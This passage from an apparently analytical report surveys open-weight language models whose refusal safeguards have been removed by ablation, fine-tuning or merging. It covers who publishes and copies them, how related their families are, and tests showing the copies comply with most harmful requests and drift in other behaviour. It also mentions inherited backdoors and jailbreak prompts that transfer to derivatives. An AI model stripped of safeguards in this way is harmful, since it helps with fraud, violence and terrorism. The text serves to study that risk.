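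Sokhansanj judged from the repositories that most providers are individuals or small teams, not institutions. Their reasons vary and are not always criminal. Weidmann told NPR, in a report that WXXI News carried, that he objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models should not belong only to the powerful. He regards the tool as neutral and compares AI models to search engines.

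Companies take part as well. Venice.ai, which sells access to a range of models, commissioned a well-known hobbyist to remove the safeguards from a Mistral model. According to 10a Labs, other people then published 73 repackaged versions of the result. Lin and colleagues found firms uploading whole series of models for offensive cybersecurity work. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes another start-up that offers modified models through a browser or a programming interface, so its customers don't need to download anything.

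Hosted services like these were still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj looked through the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted AI, and found one uncensored model. If hosting becomes more common, some users of safeguard-removed models will again depend on an operator who can see their requests and cut them off. SC Media reports that the start-up offers customers a moderation layer with rules they can set themselves, but has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

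### The people who copy the results

10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, who do not outnumber the producers. Only 24 percent of producers also redistribute. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the compressed copies. The largest made 2,905, or 36 percent, and runs a partly automated service. Users have sent it requests in some 3,000 public discussions. The third-largest made only 364, a small by-product of a project that has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind. That account's owner claims to be on the largest account's team, so the three may not be fully independent.

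The number of accounts is an imperfect measure of the number of people. Sokhansanj took the largest redistributor to be a single contributor, but 10a Labs found that it describes itself as a team. It was by far the most active account in both surveys. Sokhansanj counted 1,593 of its repositories in September 2025, and 10a Labs counted 2,905 six months later. Some of the difference comes from the search terms, but the account had evidently kept adding repositories quickly.

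10a Labs found no sign that these redistributors coordinate with the producers. They take whatever is public, and some work from users' requests. A producer may therefore never learn that a copy exists.

The 3,471 originals have 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 each. Other people made about 1,800 of those copies from one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, while everybody else's models average fewer than two. These figures count repositories, and a single repository may contain the same model at several levels of compression. They also leave out copies on private computers and on sites that 10a Labs did not search, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had also spread to at least one of five other hosting platforms.

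10a Labs argues that copying makes the population of modified models durable, because a copied model no longer depends on the account that first published it. That seems right up to a point, but a typical original with one or two copies is still fairly fragile. If the same large redistributor hosts both copies, losing that account could remove both. The popular models are the durable ones, and presumably also the ones people would most want to correct if something turned out to be wrong with them.

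### Downloads and users

The 8,608 repositories that Sokhansanj found had about 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 that had no figures. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million at the time. Five accounts served 60.6 percent of the tracked downloads, and 20 accounts served 85.8 percent. The paper's abstract attributes the 60 percent to the top 5 percent of accounts, but this must be a slip, because 5 percent of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 20 alone served more than 60 percent. 10a Labs repeats the slip and also gives the figure as a share of models instead of downloads.

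The 43.1 million downloads do not show how many users there are, because the number of downloads per person varies and Hugging Face does not publish it. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time a new machine starts, so one developer who starts 40 machines a day could add 1,200 downloads in a month. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the market for open models, used Hugging Face's internal records with duplicates removed and describes the public figures as less precise.

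Sokhansanj found that repositories labelled as compressed made up 47.5 percent of the total but only 10.1 percent of tracked downloads. The 10.1 percent is probably too low, so compressed copies may matter more to actual distribution than it suggests. Sokhansanj inferred compression from the descriptions without checking the files, and counted anything unlabelled as full precision. The largest redistributor, which deals mainly in compressed copies, had 21.5 percent of tracked downloads on its own, which is hard to explain unless many compressed copies lacked a label.

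Hugging Face's download figures can also understate how many people use a model. A student who downloads a model once may pass the file to friends, and the figures won't include their copies. A company that hosts a model can serve thousands of customers from one download.

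## How closely the models are related

The roughly 4,000 modified models in the surveys may amount to far fewer distinct systems, depending on how closely they are related. Some researchers have traced which models were made from which, and their records point to a handful of large groups. Others have compared the models' answers and found that even models from separate groups often make the same mistakes.

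### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to build family trees. A model's metadata are short structured entries such as its licence, languages and task. They also name its parent, the model it was made from, if the uploader has declared one. The trees link models to these declared parents. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 members in five generations. IBM's own model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are compressed copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children. Some lines elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

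The researchers then measured how similar related fine-tunes were. They left out merges, which have more than one parent, as well as compressed copies and adapters, which rarely have descendants. For each pair of models, they counted the terms in the metadata, gave more weight to terms that few models use, and calculated how closely the two sets of counts matched. Scores ranged from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for the same mix of terms. They repeated the comparison with other formulas and with model cards, the longer documents that describe each model, and found the same general pattern.

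Members of a family were more alike than models paired at random. But siblings, which are fine-tunes of the same parent, resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, a model would be closer to its parent than to its sibling, because one set of changes would separate it from the parent and two sets from the sibling. Laufer and colleagues conclude that people tend to change models in the same direction, so siblings come to share traits that their parent lacks.

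The records show several of these shared changes. Large source models often list many languages, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, usually including English. A child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates that software wrote them. Licences change in 15 percent of parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones, even where this may breach the original licence. Siblings could also look more alike because they share a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself would not normally have, but the tag can't be the whole explanation because the model cards gave a similar result.

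Laufer and colleagues compared what people and software had written about the models, not how the models behave. Two fine-tunes with the same licence, language and software library could look nearly identical even if only one refused to explain bomb-making. Two people could also apply the same tool to the same source model, get almost the same weights and describe them quite differently. The trees treat each size of a model as a separate root, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes in one Alibaba series, count as unrelated.

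### An effective number of families

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by 10a Labs, groups safeguard-removed models by the origin of their source models. About 57 percent came from Western source models, 38 percent from Chinese ones and 1 percent from those of other countries, while 4 percent were of unknown origin. Multiplying each group's percentage by a model family's share of that group gives a rough breakdown of all the safeguard-removed models by family.

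| Model family | Share of its group | Approximate share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 52% of Western | 30% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 80% of Chinese | 30% |
| Gemma (Google) | 17% of Western | 10% |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | 15% of Western | 9% |
| Everything else | | 21% |

Squaring each of these shares and adding the squares gives the chance that two repositories picked at random belong to the same family. Dividing one by that sum reduces the shares to a single number, the number of equally large families that would produce the same chance. Economists call the sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. *Economies of Open Intelligence* applies it to downloads of open models.

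The 21 percent in the last row is a problem, because it could be one family or hundreds. If it consists of very many tiny families, their squares add almost nothing, and the effective number is

1 ÷ (0.30² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.09²) = 1 ÷ 0.198 ≈ 5.0.

If it is all one family, the effective number is

1 ÷ (0.198 + 0.21²) = 1 ÷ 0.242 ≈ 4.1.

By this measure, the thousands of repositories are equivalent to between four and five families of equal size. Two repositories picked at random would belong to the same family 20% to 25% of the time.

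The calculation depends on some debatable assumptions. The shares count repositories, including compressed copies, rather than downloads or use, so a family whose models people copy more often gets more weight. The breakdown by family leaves out merges, and the percentages within the Western group cover only the repositories whose source 10a Labs could identify, so multiplying them by 57 percent gives an approximate result.

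Chinese source models accounted for 1 percent of new repositories in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. If new models now split evenly between Western and Chinese sources, and each family keeps its share of its group, Qwen would account for 40 percent of new models and the effective number would fall to between 3.7 and 4.2.

The most important assumption is that a family is the right unit. The Llama family includes several generations and sizes of model, which Meta trained separately. 10a Labs credited one producer with using 72 source families, so it evidently defined families more narrowly in that count. Counting source models instead of families would give a higher effective number, perhaps several times higher.

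The five families differ from the five groups in the earlier example of 1,000 systems, where all the members of a group were identical and the groups were independent of one another. Real families aren't independent, and their members aren't identical. How much the members differ depends on what each derivative keeps from its source.

### What a derivative keeps

*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) lists what a fine-tuned model inherits from its source model. Câmara founded a company that builds its own language models, and so has an interest in showing the limits of adapting other people's. But the list draws mostly on earlier research by others.

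A model learns most of its facts in its original training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style and a format. Fine-tuning can also add facts, but the model learns them slowly and produces more falsehoods as it learns them.

A fine-tune normally also keeps its source's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, the pieces a model processes. Replacing it means retraining the model's input layer. Câmara compared tokenizers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Amharic version took 8.3 times as many tokens as the English one with Mistral 7B's tokenizer, but 3.8 times as many with Qwen 2.5's. Anyone who fine-tunes Mistral 7B for Ethiopian users therefore starts with a tokenizer that is inefficient for Amharic.

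A derivative starts with the opinions its source model expresses, which tend to follow those of the people who wrote most of the source's original training text. It also starts with any private or copyrighted text the source memorised, and possibly with backdoors, since some hidden behaviours have survived later safety training. The source's licence still legally binds the derivative, but the licence changes that Laufer and colleagues recorded suggest that many people ignore it.

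*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which prompts designed to defeat a source model worked better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed for unrelated models. Flaws pass from parent to child but not the other way, so a weakness in Llama could affect thousands of derivatives, while one that a hobbyist introduces affects only that model and its derivatives. Even if a model has no refusals left to defeat, an inherited weakness could make it easier for a stranger to take control of it from its owner through a doctored web page.

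Câmara's list is less useful for predicting dispositions such as caution or honesty. The film-review experiment showed that a little further training can produce behavior that one wouldn't expect from the source model. A derivative's family name is therefore a better guide to its knowledge, and to which tricks work on it, than to its caution. Refusal ablation changes less than most fine-tuning is meant to change, so the resulting model is more likely to resemble its source closely, but this isn't guaranteed.

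### Merges and undeclared parents

A merge can inherit from every model that went into it. In the invented history of Tern, the second hobbyist's merge has two parents but only one original ancestor, so it would be counted in the Tern family. Many real merges also have a single original ancestor, because the usual methods combine corresponding weights and so need models with the same internal layout. A merge of two families would be harder to classify. It could be counted as half of each, but it might not behave like an even mix of the two.

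10a Labs found few merges, most commonly of Llama and Mistral models, so merging would not change the effective number much. But it does make faults harder to trace. If a merged model contains a backdoor, an investigator has to check every parent, and each parent may itself be a merge. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could become connected in a single network.

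Many models have no declared parent. 10a Labs could not determine the source of about 6 percent of the repositories it identified. Most of these were compressed copies of models with custom names. Declarations can also be wrong, since nobody checks them.

Published weights are also evidence of how closely models are related. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so close relatives have similar numbers in the same positions. Ogawa and colleagues describe an earlier method, MoTHer, which links the models whose weights are closest and uses the statistical spread of the weights to judge which of two models came first. In their tests, a method based on the distance between weights found every parent-child link but did not identify which model was the parent.

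Users can't see a hosted model's weights, so Ogawa and colleagues looked for a method that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to given pieces of text. Training a model on a set of examples makes it assign them a higher probability, and its descendants largely keep the increase. Suppose someone trains a model on arithmetic, and someone else then trains the result on translation. The final model should do better than its parent on the translation examples and about the same on the arithmetic ones. It should do better than its grandparent on both. A true parent therefore differs from its child on only one task. Their main method scores every possible pair by this rule and then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

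They tested the method on 25 small trees grown from two Llama models and one Qwen model. With access to the original training examples, the method identified the right parent 74 percent of the time, and a simpler variant did so 84 percent of the time. With similar examples that the models had not seen in training, the main method's accuracy fell to 56 percent and the variant's to 50 percent. Guessing that every model came straight from the root would have been right 32 percent of the time.

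These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew every training task, had every intermediate model, and left out merges. A hobbyist's model on Hugging Face may have an undisclosed training set and a parent that has since disappeared. Its weights are available, however, so comparing weights, which is the more reliable method, is usually possible.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses people who lie about a model's origin, either to hide copying or to claim credit for someone else's model. The method subtracts the child's weights from the supposed parent's, builds a third model from the difference, and gives all three models the same test inputs. If the claim is true, the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge in the third model should together match the parent's. The parent's owner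 must supply the test data and the parent's starting weights, so the method suits ownership disputes better than a census of thousands of anonymous uploads.

### The same wrong answers

A model's descent is only indirect evidence of how it behaves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) directly compared 349 open models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.7 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random, and every pair exceeded that random rate. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and fewer options per question, the average was about 60 percent, against a random rate of 33 percent.

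Related models agreed on moderately more of their joint errors than unrelated ones. In the first dataset, two models of average accuracy agreed on about 40 percent of their joint errors if they had different developers and different architectures (the internal design of the source model). A shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer added 6.6, so two models that shared both would agree on roughly 54 percent. More accurate models agreed more, even when they had different developers and architectures.

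That suggests the four or five families are less independent than the calculation implies. However, comparing with the random rate exaggerates the effect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Good students from different schools often choose the same wrong answer on an exam. Some of the agreement between unrelated models may have the same cause, rather than shared training data.

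A few pairs of models made almost the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Such a close match would be very surprising in unrelated models, so comparing errors may sometimes reveal a relationship that official records leave out.

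Forecasting gives another way to express the overlap. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had models predict the answers to 50 questions and measured how strongly their errors went together, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models from four families. When N forecasters all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the average of their forecasts is about as good as that of

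N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. Adding more hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.40, a thousand models would be worth about 2.5. In the experiment, a market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent that one copy managed alone.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. They are higher partly because the paper calculates error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each model's predicted probability. By this measure, two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no sources. The study also found signs that the models had seen some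 outcomes in training.

### Similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to requests that have no right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They used a separate program to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. In 79 percent of cases, answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Many of the metaphors compared time to a river.

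Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Jiang and colleagues had reported that the metaphors formed two visible groups, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with several methods, all of which contradicted it. They also objected to the comparison with answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2. Two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a motto, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues themselves call that figure a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

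Schaeffer and colleagues found that some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. In a population of models with many users, two people who give the same model different instructions may therefore get less similar results than the experiment suggests.

### What this implies for safeguard-removed models

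These studies mostly concern ordinary models. The 25 models that Jiang and colleagues present in detail are the strongest or largest from major families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested three commercial models. Kim and colleagues' sample is more relevant because it includes fine-tunes by individuals, some of whom may have removed refusals. But they grouped models by features such as developer, architecture, size and accuracy, not by whether anyone had removed the safeguards. They also started from the 500 most accurate models and kept at most five from any one individual, which would exclude most of a prolific producer's work.

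Safeguard-removed models may be at least as alike as the models in that sample, because most come from a few families and many are similar in size. 10a Labs found that 41 percent have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size make more similar errors. But small models tend to be less accurate, and less accurate models were less alike.

A greater difficulty is that two models can make the same errors, such as getting the same history question wrong, and still differ in how readily they deceive someone. The forecasting formula doesn't help either, because it describes the effect of averaging many predictions, while in the weakest-link scenario one unusual model is enough to cause harm. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers or families can overstate how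 varied a set of models is, and recommends measuring their behaviour and checking it against the failure that matters. For distributed risk, that would mean giving many derivatives and their source models the same tests of caution and honesty.

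## Comparisons of original models with refusal-ablated copies

Comparing a modified model with its original can show how many refusals were removed and whether anything else changed. Most published tests measure only refusals. Far fewer look for side effects, and two that did so on publicly available copies both used models from the same Hugging Face account.

### Compliance with harmful requests

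In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 harmful requests. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent.

DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. The requests covered fraud, physical harm, discrimination and misinformation, and many concerned conduct that European or Chinese rules restrict. All but three were plain requests with no attempt to trick the model. Sokhansanj avoided the standard collections of harmful requests because people who remove safeguards may have trained their models on those collections, which would have distorted the results.

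OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified each answer as a refusal (bare, with a reason or with a safer alternative) or as compliant (vague or complete). Vague and complete answers both counted towards the compliance rate, and gibberish counted as a refusal. The rate does not measure whether answers were correct or useful. To check the scoring, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers himself. GPT-5's labels for whether an answer complied matched his in 99.7 percent of cases, compared with 68.3 percent for Llama 3.3.

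The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave figures of 74.1 percent for the modified models and 18.8 percent for the originals. It covered the same 25 models as the journal article but used a different scorer, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. Sokhansanj later found that this scorer matched his own labels only 89.0 percent of the time. The change of scorer probably explains most of the difference between the two versions' figures, although they also describe the requests slightly differently. Anyone relying on the exact percentages should consult the two-page notice about the article that the journal published in January 2026.

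Both versions compare the averages of two groups of models, so the headline figures don't show how much any particular model changed. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 modified models were derived directly from one of the five originals. The preprint lists their individual rates.

| Original | Original's compliance rate | Modification | Copy's compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | Refusal ablation | 67% |
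| Qwen2.5-32B | 12% | Refusal ablation | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12% | Refusal ablation, then fine-tuning | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41% | Labelled only "uncensored" | 59% |

Ablation alone raised compliance by 63 points in one Qwen model and 70 in the other. The DeepSeek model refused less often before ablation, but its ablated copy still refused more often than either ablated Qwen model. All of these models are now old, so the table is better evidence of what the methods can do than of how current models behave.

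In the preprint, the 20 modified models had compliance rates from 35 to 96 percent. The lowest rate was below the unmodified DeepSeek model's 41 percent, so a label such as "abliterated" doesn't guarantee that a model will comply more often than an unmodified one. Some of this variation may have come from the scoring, because the standard deviation fell from 16.2 points in the preprint to 11.4 in the published article. Model size made no consistent difference. Derivatives of Llama were among the least compliant, but Sokhansanj found no general pattern and called the results idiosyncratic.

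The 80.0 percent also reflects methods other than refusal ablation. Fifteen of the 20 models have "abliterated" in their names, and the makers of at least four of these had trained them further. By the preprint's figures, the fifteen complied with an average of about 72 percent of requests, and the other five with 82 percent. The most compliant model, a merge of other models, complied with 96 percent, while one of the models merged into it complied with 88 percent. Combining methods can evidently work better than ablation, but five models are too few to show that other methods do so on their own.

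Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, rose from almost nothing to more than 75 percent. It rose least for requests that invited prejudice. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove safeguards may not treat prejudice as a priority. This explanation would fit fine-tuning better than ablation, because fine-tuning lets the maker choose examples of the desired answers.

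### A test of help with terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism (2026) piloted its benchmark on 27 models, including two whose safeguards third parties had removed. Overall, the models refused 57 percent of requests. One of the two modified models complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with 100 percent.

The organisation's founder and executive director runs the benchmark and wrote up the results. He is also chief executive of QuantSpark AI, and Tech Against Terrorism offers to help developers build safeguards, so both he and the organisation have a stake in how seriously people take the problem.

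He doesn't name the two models in the pilot or say how their safeguards were removed. The team compared each model with its standard version, but he doesn't report separate results for the standard versions. The 89 and 100 percent figures therefore confirm that some public copies refuse almost nothing, but they don't show how much the removal changed the models or whether ablation was responsible.

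The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the team had identified. The team put each request to a model only once and did not follow up if the model refused. This probably understates what a persistent user could get from an ordinary model, but a user would gain little by persisting with a model that already complies with 89 percent of requests.

Ordinary safeguards were also weak against requests that claimed a research purpose. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research and the technical content stayed the same. These averages include the two modified models. If every model received the same number of requests, and these two complied about equally often whatever the stated purpose, they would account for about 7 of the 17 percentage points. The other 25 models would then have complied with about 11 percent of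 the openly malicious requests. An attacker who can lie convincingly may therefore get substantial help from an ordinary model, so removing the refusals helps that attacker less than the compliance rates suggest.

### Stock calls by two pairs of models

Refusal ablation is intended to make a model comply with more harmful requests. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła looked for other changes. Fafuła had original models and their ablated copies predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, a task that neither had any reason to refuse.

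Fafuła already ran a non-commercial simulation of an investment fund, in which AI models write reports about companies and debate them. He saved the reports and debates for 60 companies over 18 weeks. Each model, acting as research director, then read the same material and made a decision about each company. It also had to give its confidence, the number of weeks the decision covered, the risks, an event that would change the decision, and a one-sentence argument against it.

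He tested an original model from Google's Gemma 4 family, another from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and an ablated copy of each. He ran each call five times because a model's answers could vary, for a total of 60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 calls per model and 21,600 in all.

Fafuła chose share prices over a week because they are close to unpredictable. A model with no useful knowledge of the outcome still has to lean one way or the other, so a consistent difference between two models given the same reports is more likely to reflect inclination than skill.

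| Change from original to ablated copy | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the sentence against its own call | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that sentence | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words of that sentence | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
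| Calls that covered only one week | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

The ablated Gemma predicted a rise in about 660 more of its 5,400 forecasts than the original did, and the ablated Qwen did so in about 400 more. Both ablated copies wrote longer sentences arguing against their own forecasts, with fewer words expressing doubt and more concessions.

After ablation, Qwen's average stated confidence rose by about 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1, while Gemma's fell by less than 0.01. Even so, the share of Gemma's calls with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16 to 30 percent, probably because many had been only slightly above that level.

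The ablated Gemma stated lower confidence but was no less decisive. In all four models, the five attempts at the same decision agreed more than 90 percent of the time. The ablated Gemma's stated confidence could therefore have misled anyone who used it to judge how firmly the model would act.

None of the models showed skill at investing. On the larger companies, the ablated Gemma gained an average of 0.57 percent in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61 percent in weeks when it fell, while the original's average return was near zero in both. Betting on rises more often would produce this pattern, even with no better information about the companies.

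### The controls and a faulty copy

The market's 15.4 percent rise over the period can't by itself explain the difference in optimism, because each ablated copy read the same reports as its original. The ablated copies were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen. The difference was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks for each family.

Share prices tend to move together, so 60 calls made in the same week are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. To allow for this, Fafuła drew 5,000 random samples of 18 weeks from the original 18, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference for each sample. The middle 95 percent of results ran from 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and from 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Both ranges are above zero, so chance variation between weeks is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

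He also checked that the ablated models had lost their refusals. On a few sensitive requests, the originals refused all or nearly all, while the copies refused at most 17 percent. In the stock task, the originals made all 10,800 of their calls without refusing. Loss of ability does not convincingly explain the results either. The two Qwen models followed the instructions equally well, although their inclinations differed considerably. The ablated Gemma did slightly worse than the original. 85 percent of its answers included a specific price or level that would reverse its call, compared with 95 percent of the original's.

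The two Gemma models differed in their templates as well as their weights. A template is a small file, usually supplied with a model, that specifies how software combines instructions and messages into the text the model reads. The ablated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its main instructions. Fafuła found this by checking how many tokens each model had received. He discarded the run and repeated all 5,400 of the ablated Gemma's calls with the original model's template.

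An earlier pilot had a similar fault. Fafuła compared an original with an ablated copy after different programs had compressed them, and concluded that ablation removed doubt. When he used uncompressed models, the copies still used fewer words of doubt, but the ablated Gemma was less confident than its original. The pilot's calls were also very unstable. With five attempts at each, 45 percent of them included at least one disagreement, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the main experiment. Fafuła attributes much of this instability to compression and a more complicated prompt.

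He treats both faults as contamination, which is right for an experiment on ablation. But people who download a modified model may get the faulty template or the effects of compression along with the missing refusals. Most repositories in the large surveys hold compressed copies. A count of distinct systems may miss some real differences in behavior if it excludes these copies on the assumption that they behave like the models they came from.

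### Predictions made in advance

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting data, a practice that keeps researchers from choosing a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results. The prediction that ablated models would be more optimistic held in both model families.

Fafuła's second prediction was that the original models would more often give a confidence of 0.45 or less. None of the four models did so in more than 0.2 percent of calls, so the test could not find a meaningful difference, and he reports the prediction as unconfirmed. He then tried a cutoff of 0.60, where the effect in Gemma was the opposite of what he had predicted. Because he chose that cutoff after seeing the data, the 16 and 30 percent figures are weaker evidence than the result on optimism.

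He had also predicted that the originals would use more words expressing doubt. The plan required him to choose the list of words before the experiment, but he chose it only afterwards. The choice affected the results. When he counted words such as "although" as doubt, the ablated Gemma appeared to express more doubt than its original, while the ablated Qwen still expressed less.

Fafuła discloses these problems, and the result on optimism doesn't depend on them. But the paper is still a draft by a single researcher, and it tests one task, in Polish, with one assigned role. Others can rerun the analysis on the 21,600 published answers, but they can't repeat the experiment exactly because the reports the models read are not public.

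Both copies also came from the same producer. Versions of that producer's models repackaged by other people make up about 14 percent of the repositories in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, so the results matter even if they apply only to that producer. The producer has not fully disclosed how it makes the copies. The experiment shows how these two copies differ from their originals, and Fafuła infers that removing refusals caused the difference.

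### Possible reasons for the optimism

Fafuła argues that the ablated models were not just expressing views that their refusals had held back, because nothing in the stock task provoked a refusal. He adds that confidence should have risen in both families if ablation simply made models less inhibited.

These points count against the simplest version of that explanation. But the signal that leads to refusal could still affect an answer when it is too weak to cause a refusal. If the signal also carries some general wariness, removing it might make a model more hopeful about a share, even though the original would never have refused to discuss it. Fafuła proposes checking whether the refusal direction overlaps with a direction for optimism or caution in each model, but has not done so.

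Almost any edit of similar size might also have changed the calls. Fafuła's four models include no control for this, such as copies of the same models with an unrelated direction erased. If those copies showed the same optimism on the task, the missing refusals would not be the cause.

The models may also have become more positive or agreeable in general, as Fafuła notes. That would fit the "bubbly persona" that the researcher Samuel Hunter described to NPR. Hunter also told NPR he was worried about what this kind of encouragement could do to someone with no other social contact. But Fafuła did not test conversation, and a tendency to predict that shares will rise is quite different from enthusiasm about a bomb.

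If the optimism does come from ablation, mixing families in a population of modified models wouldn't necessarily cancel it out, because copies from Google's and Alibaba's families changed in the same direction. A thousand trading agents running on ablated models could all buy a little too readily, whichever company had trained the originals, a small example of cumulative harm. Confidence changed differently in the two families, so testing an ablated Qwen would have given the wrong idea of what to expect from an ablated Gemma.

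### Moral judgment after ablation

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a case in which ablation changed very little apart from refusals. Ablating OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the research institute Ai2, reduced the share of requests it refused from 25 percent to zero. Its moral judgment score was 0.73 before ablation and 0.75 after.

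To look for an explanation, the study compared the model's internal state on moral and neutral texts and found three directions that together captured moral content. The refusal direction hardly overlapped with them, with only about a tenth of its length in the space they spanned. After the researcher erased the refusal direction, a simple classifier could still identify moral content from the model's internal state with 100 percent accuracy.

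Ai2 publishes versions of OLMo-3 from different stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also see when each feature appeared. The main moral directions had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining. Later training rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they changed little. Refusal developed mostly during that later training. Its similarity to the closest precursor in the earlier model was only 0.155, where 1 means the same direction. If refusal is a late addition that draws little on the model's representations of right and wrong, that would help explain why someone can remove it and leave those representations in place.

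The ablated model could still recognise wrongdoing, but it no longer refused to take part. For example, it might tell a user that fraud is wrong and then write a fraudulent email.

OLMo-3 may not be typical. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the internal state between matched requests to see which parts affected refusal. In OLMo-3, refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm. In Llama, it responded to broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. Ablation might therefore disturb moral judgment more in Llama than in OLMo-3. Llama is also one of the families whose safeguards people remove most often, while OLMo is not.

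### How both results can hold

Fafuła and Reblitz-Richardson measured different things, and a model's answers on one don't depend on its answers on the other. After refusal ablation, a model could classify bribery as wrong as reliably as before while also predicting more often that a share will rise.

The two studies also used different models and methods. Reblitz-Richardson erased one identified direction from one small model. Fafuła tested ready-made ablated copies of larger models, and the full procedure used to produce them is unknown. The producer may have made a broader edit, or the refusal direction in Gemma and Qwen may overlap with more of what the model uses to make decisions than it does in OLMo-3. Testing OLMo-3 on the stock task and Fafuła's copies on moral judgment would help separate these explanations.

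The two results suggest that a single test can't establish whether ablation changed anything besides refusal. If Fafuła had measured only whether the models followed instructions, the ablated Qwen would have looked identical to the original.

### Knowledge and truthfulness

Arditi and colleagues reported that erasing the refusal direction had little effect on a model's other abilities. One independent tester checked whether this was true of a copy that people use, an ablated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. The same producer made Fafuła's two copies and describes the method as crude.

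| Test | Original | Ablated copy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.44% | 83.78% | −0.66 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), one correct option | 40.27% | 34.52% | −5.75 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), several correct options | 58.25% | 51.39% | −6.87 |

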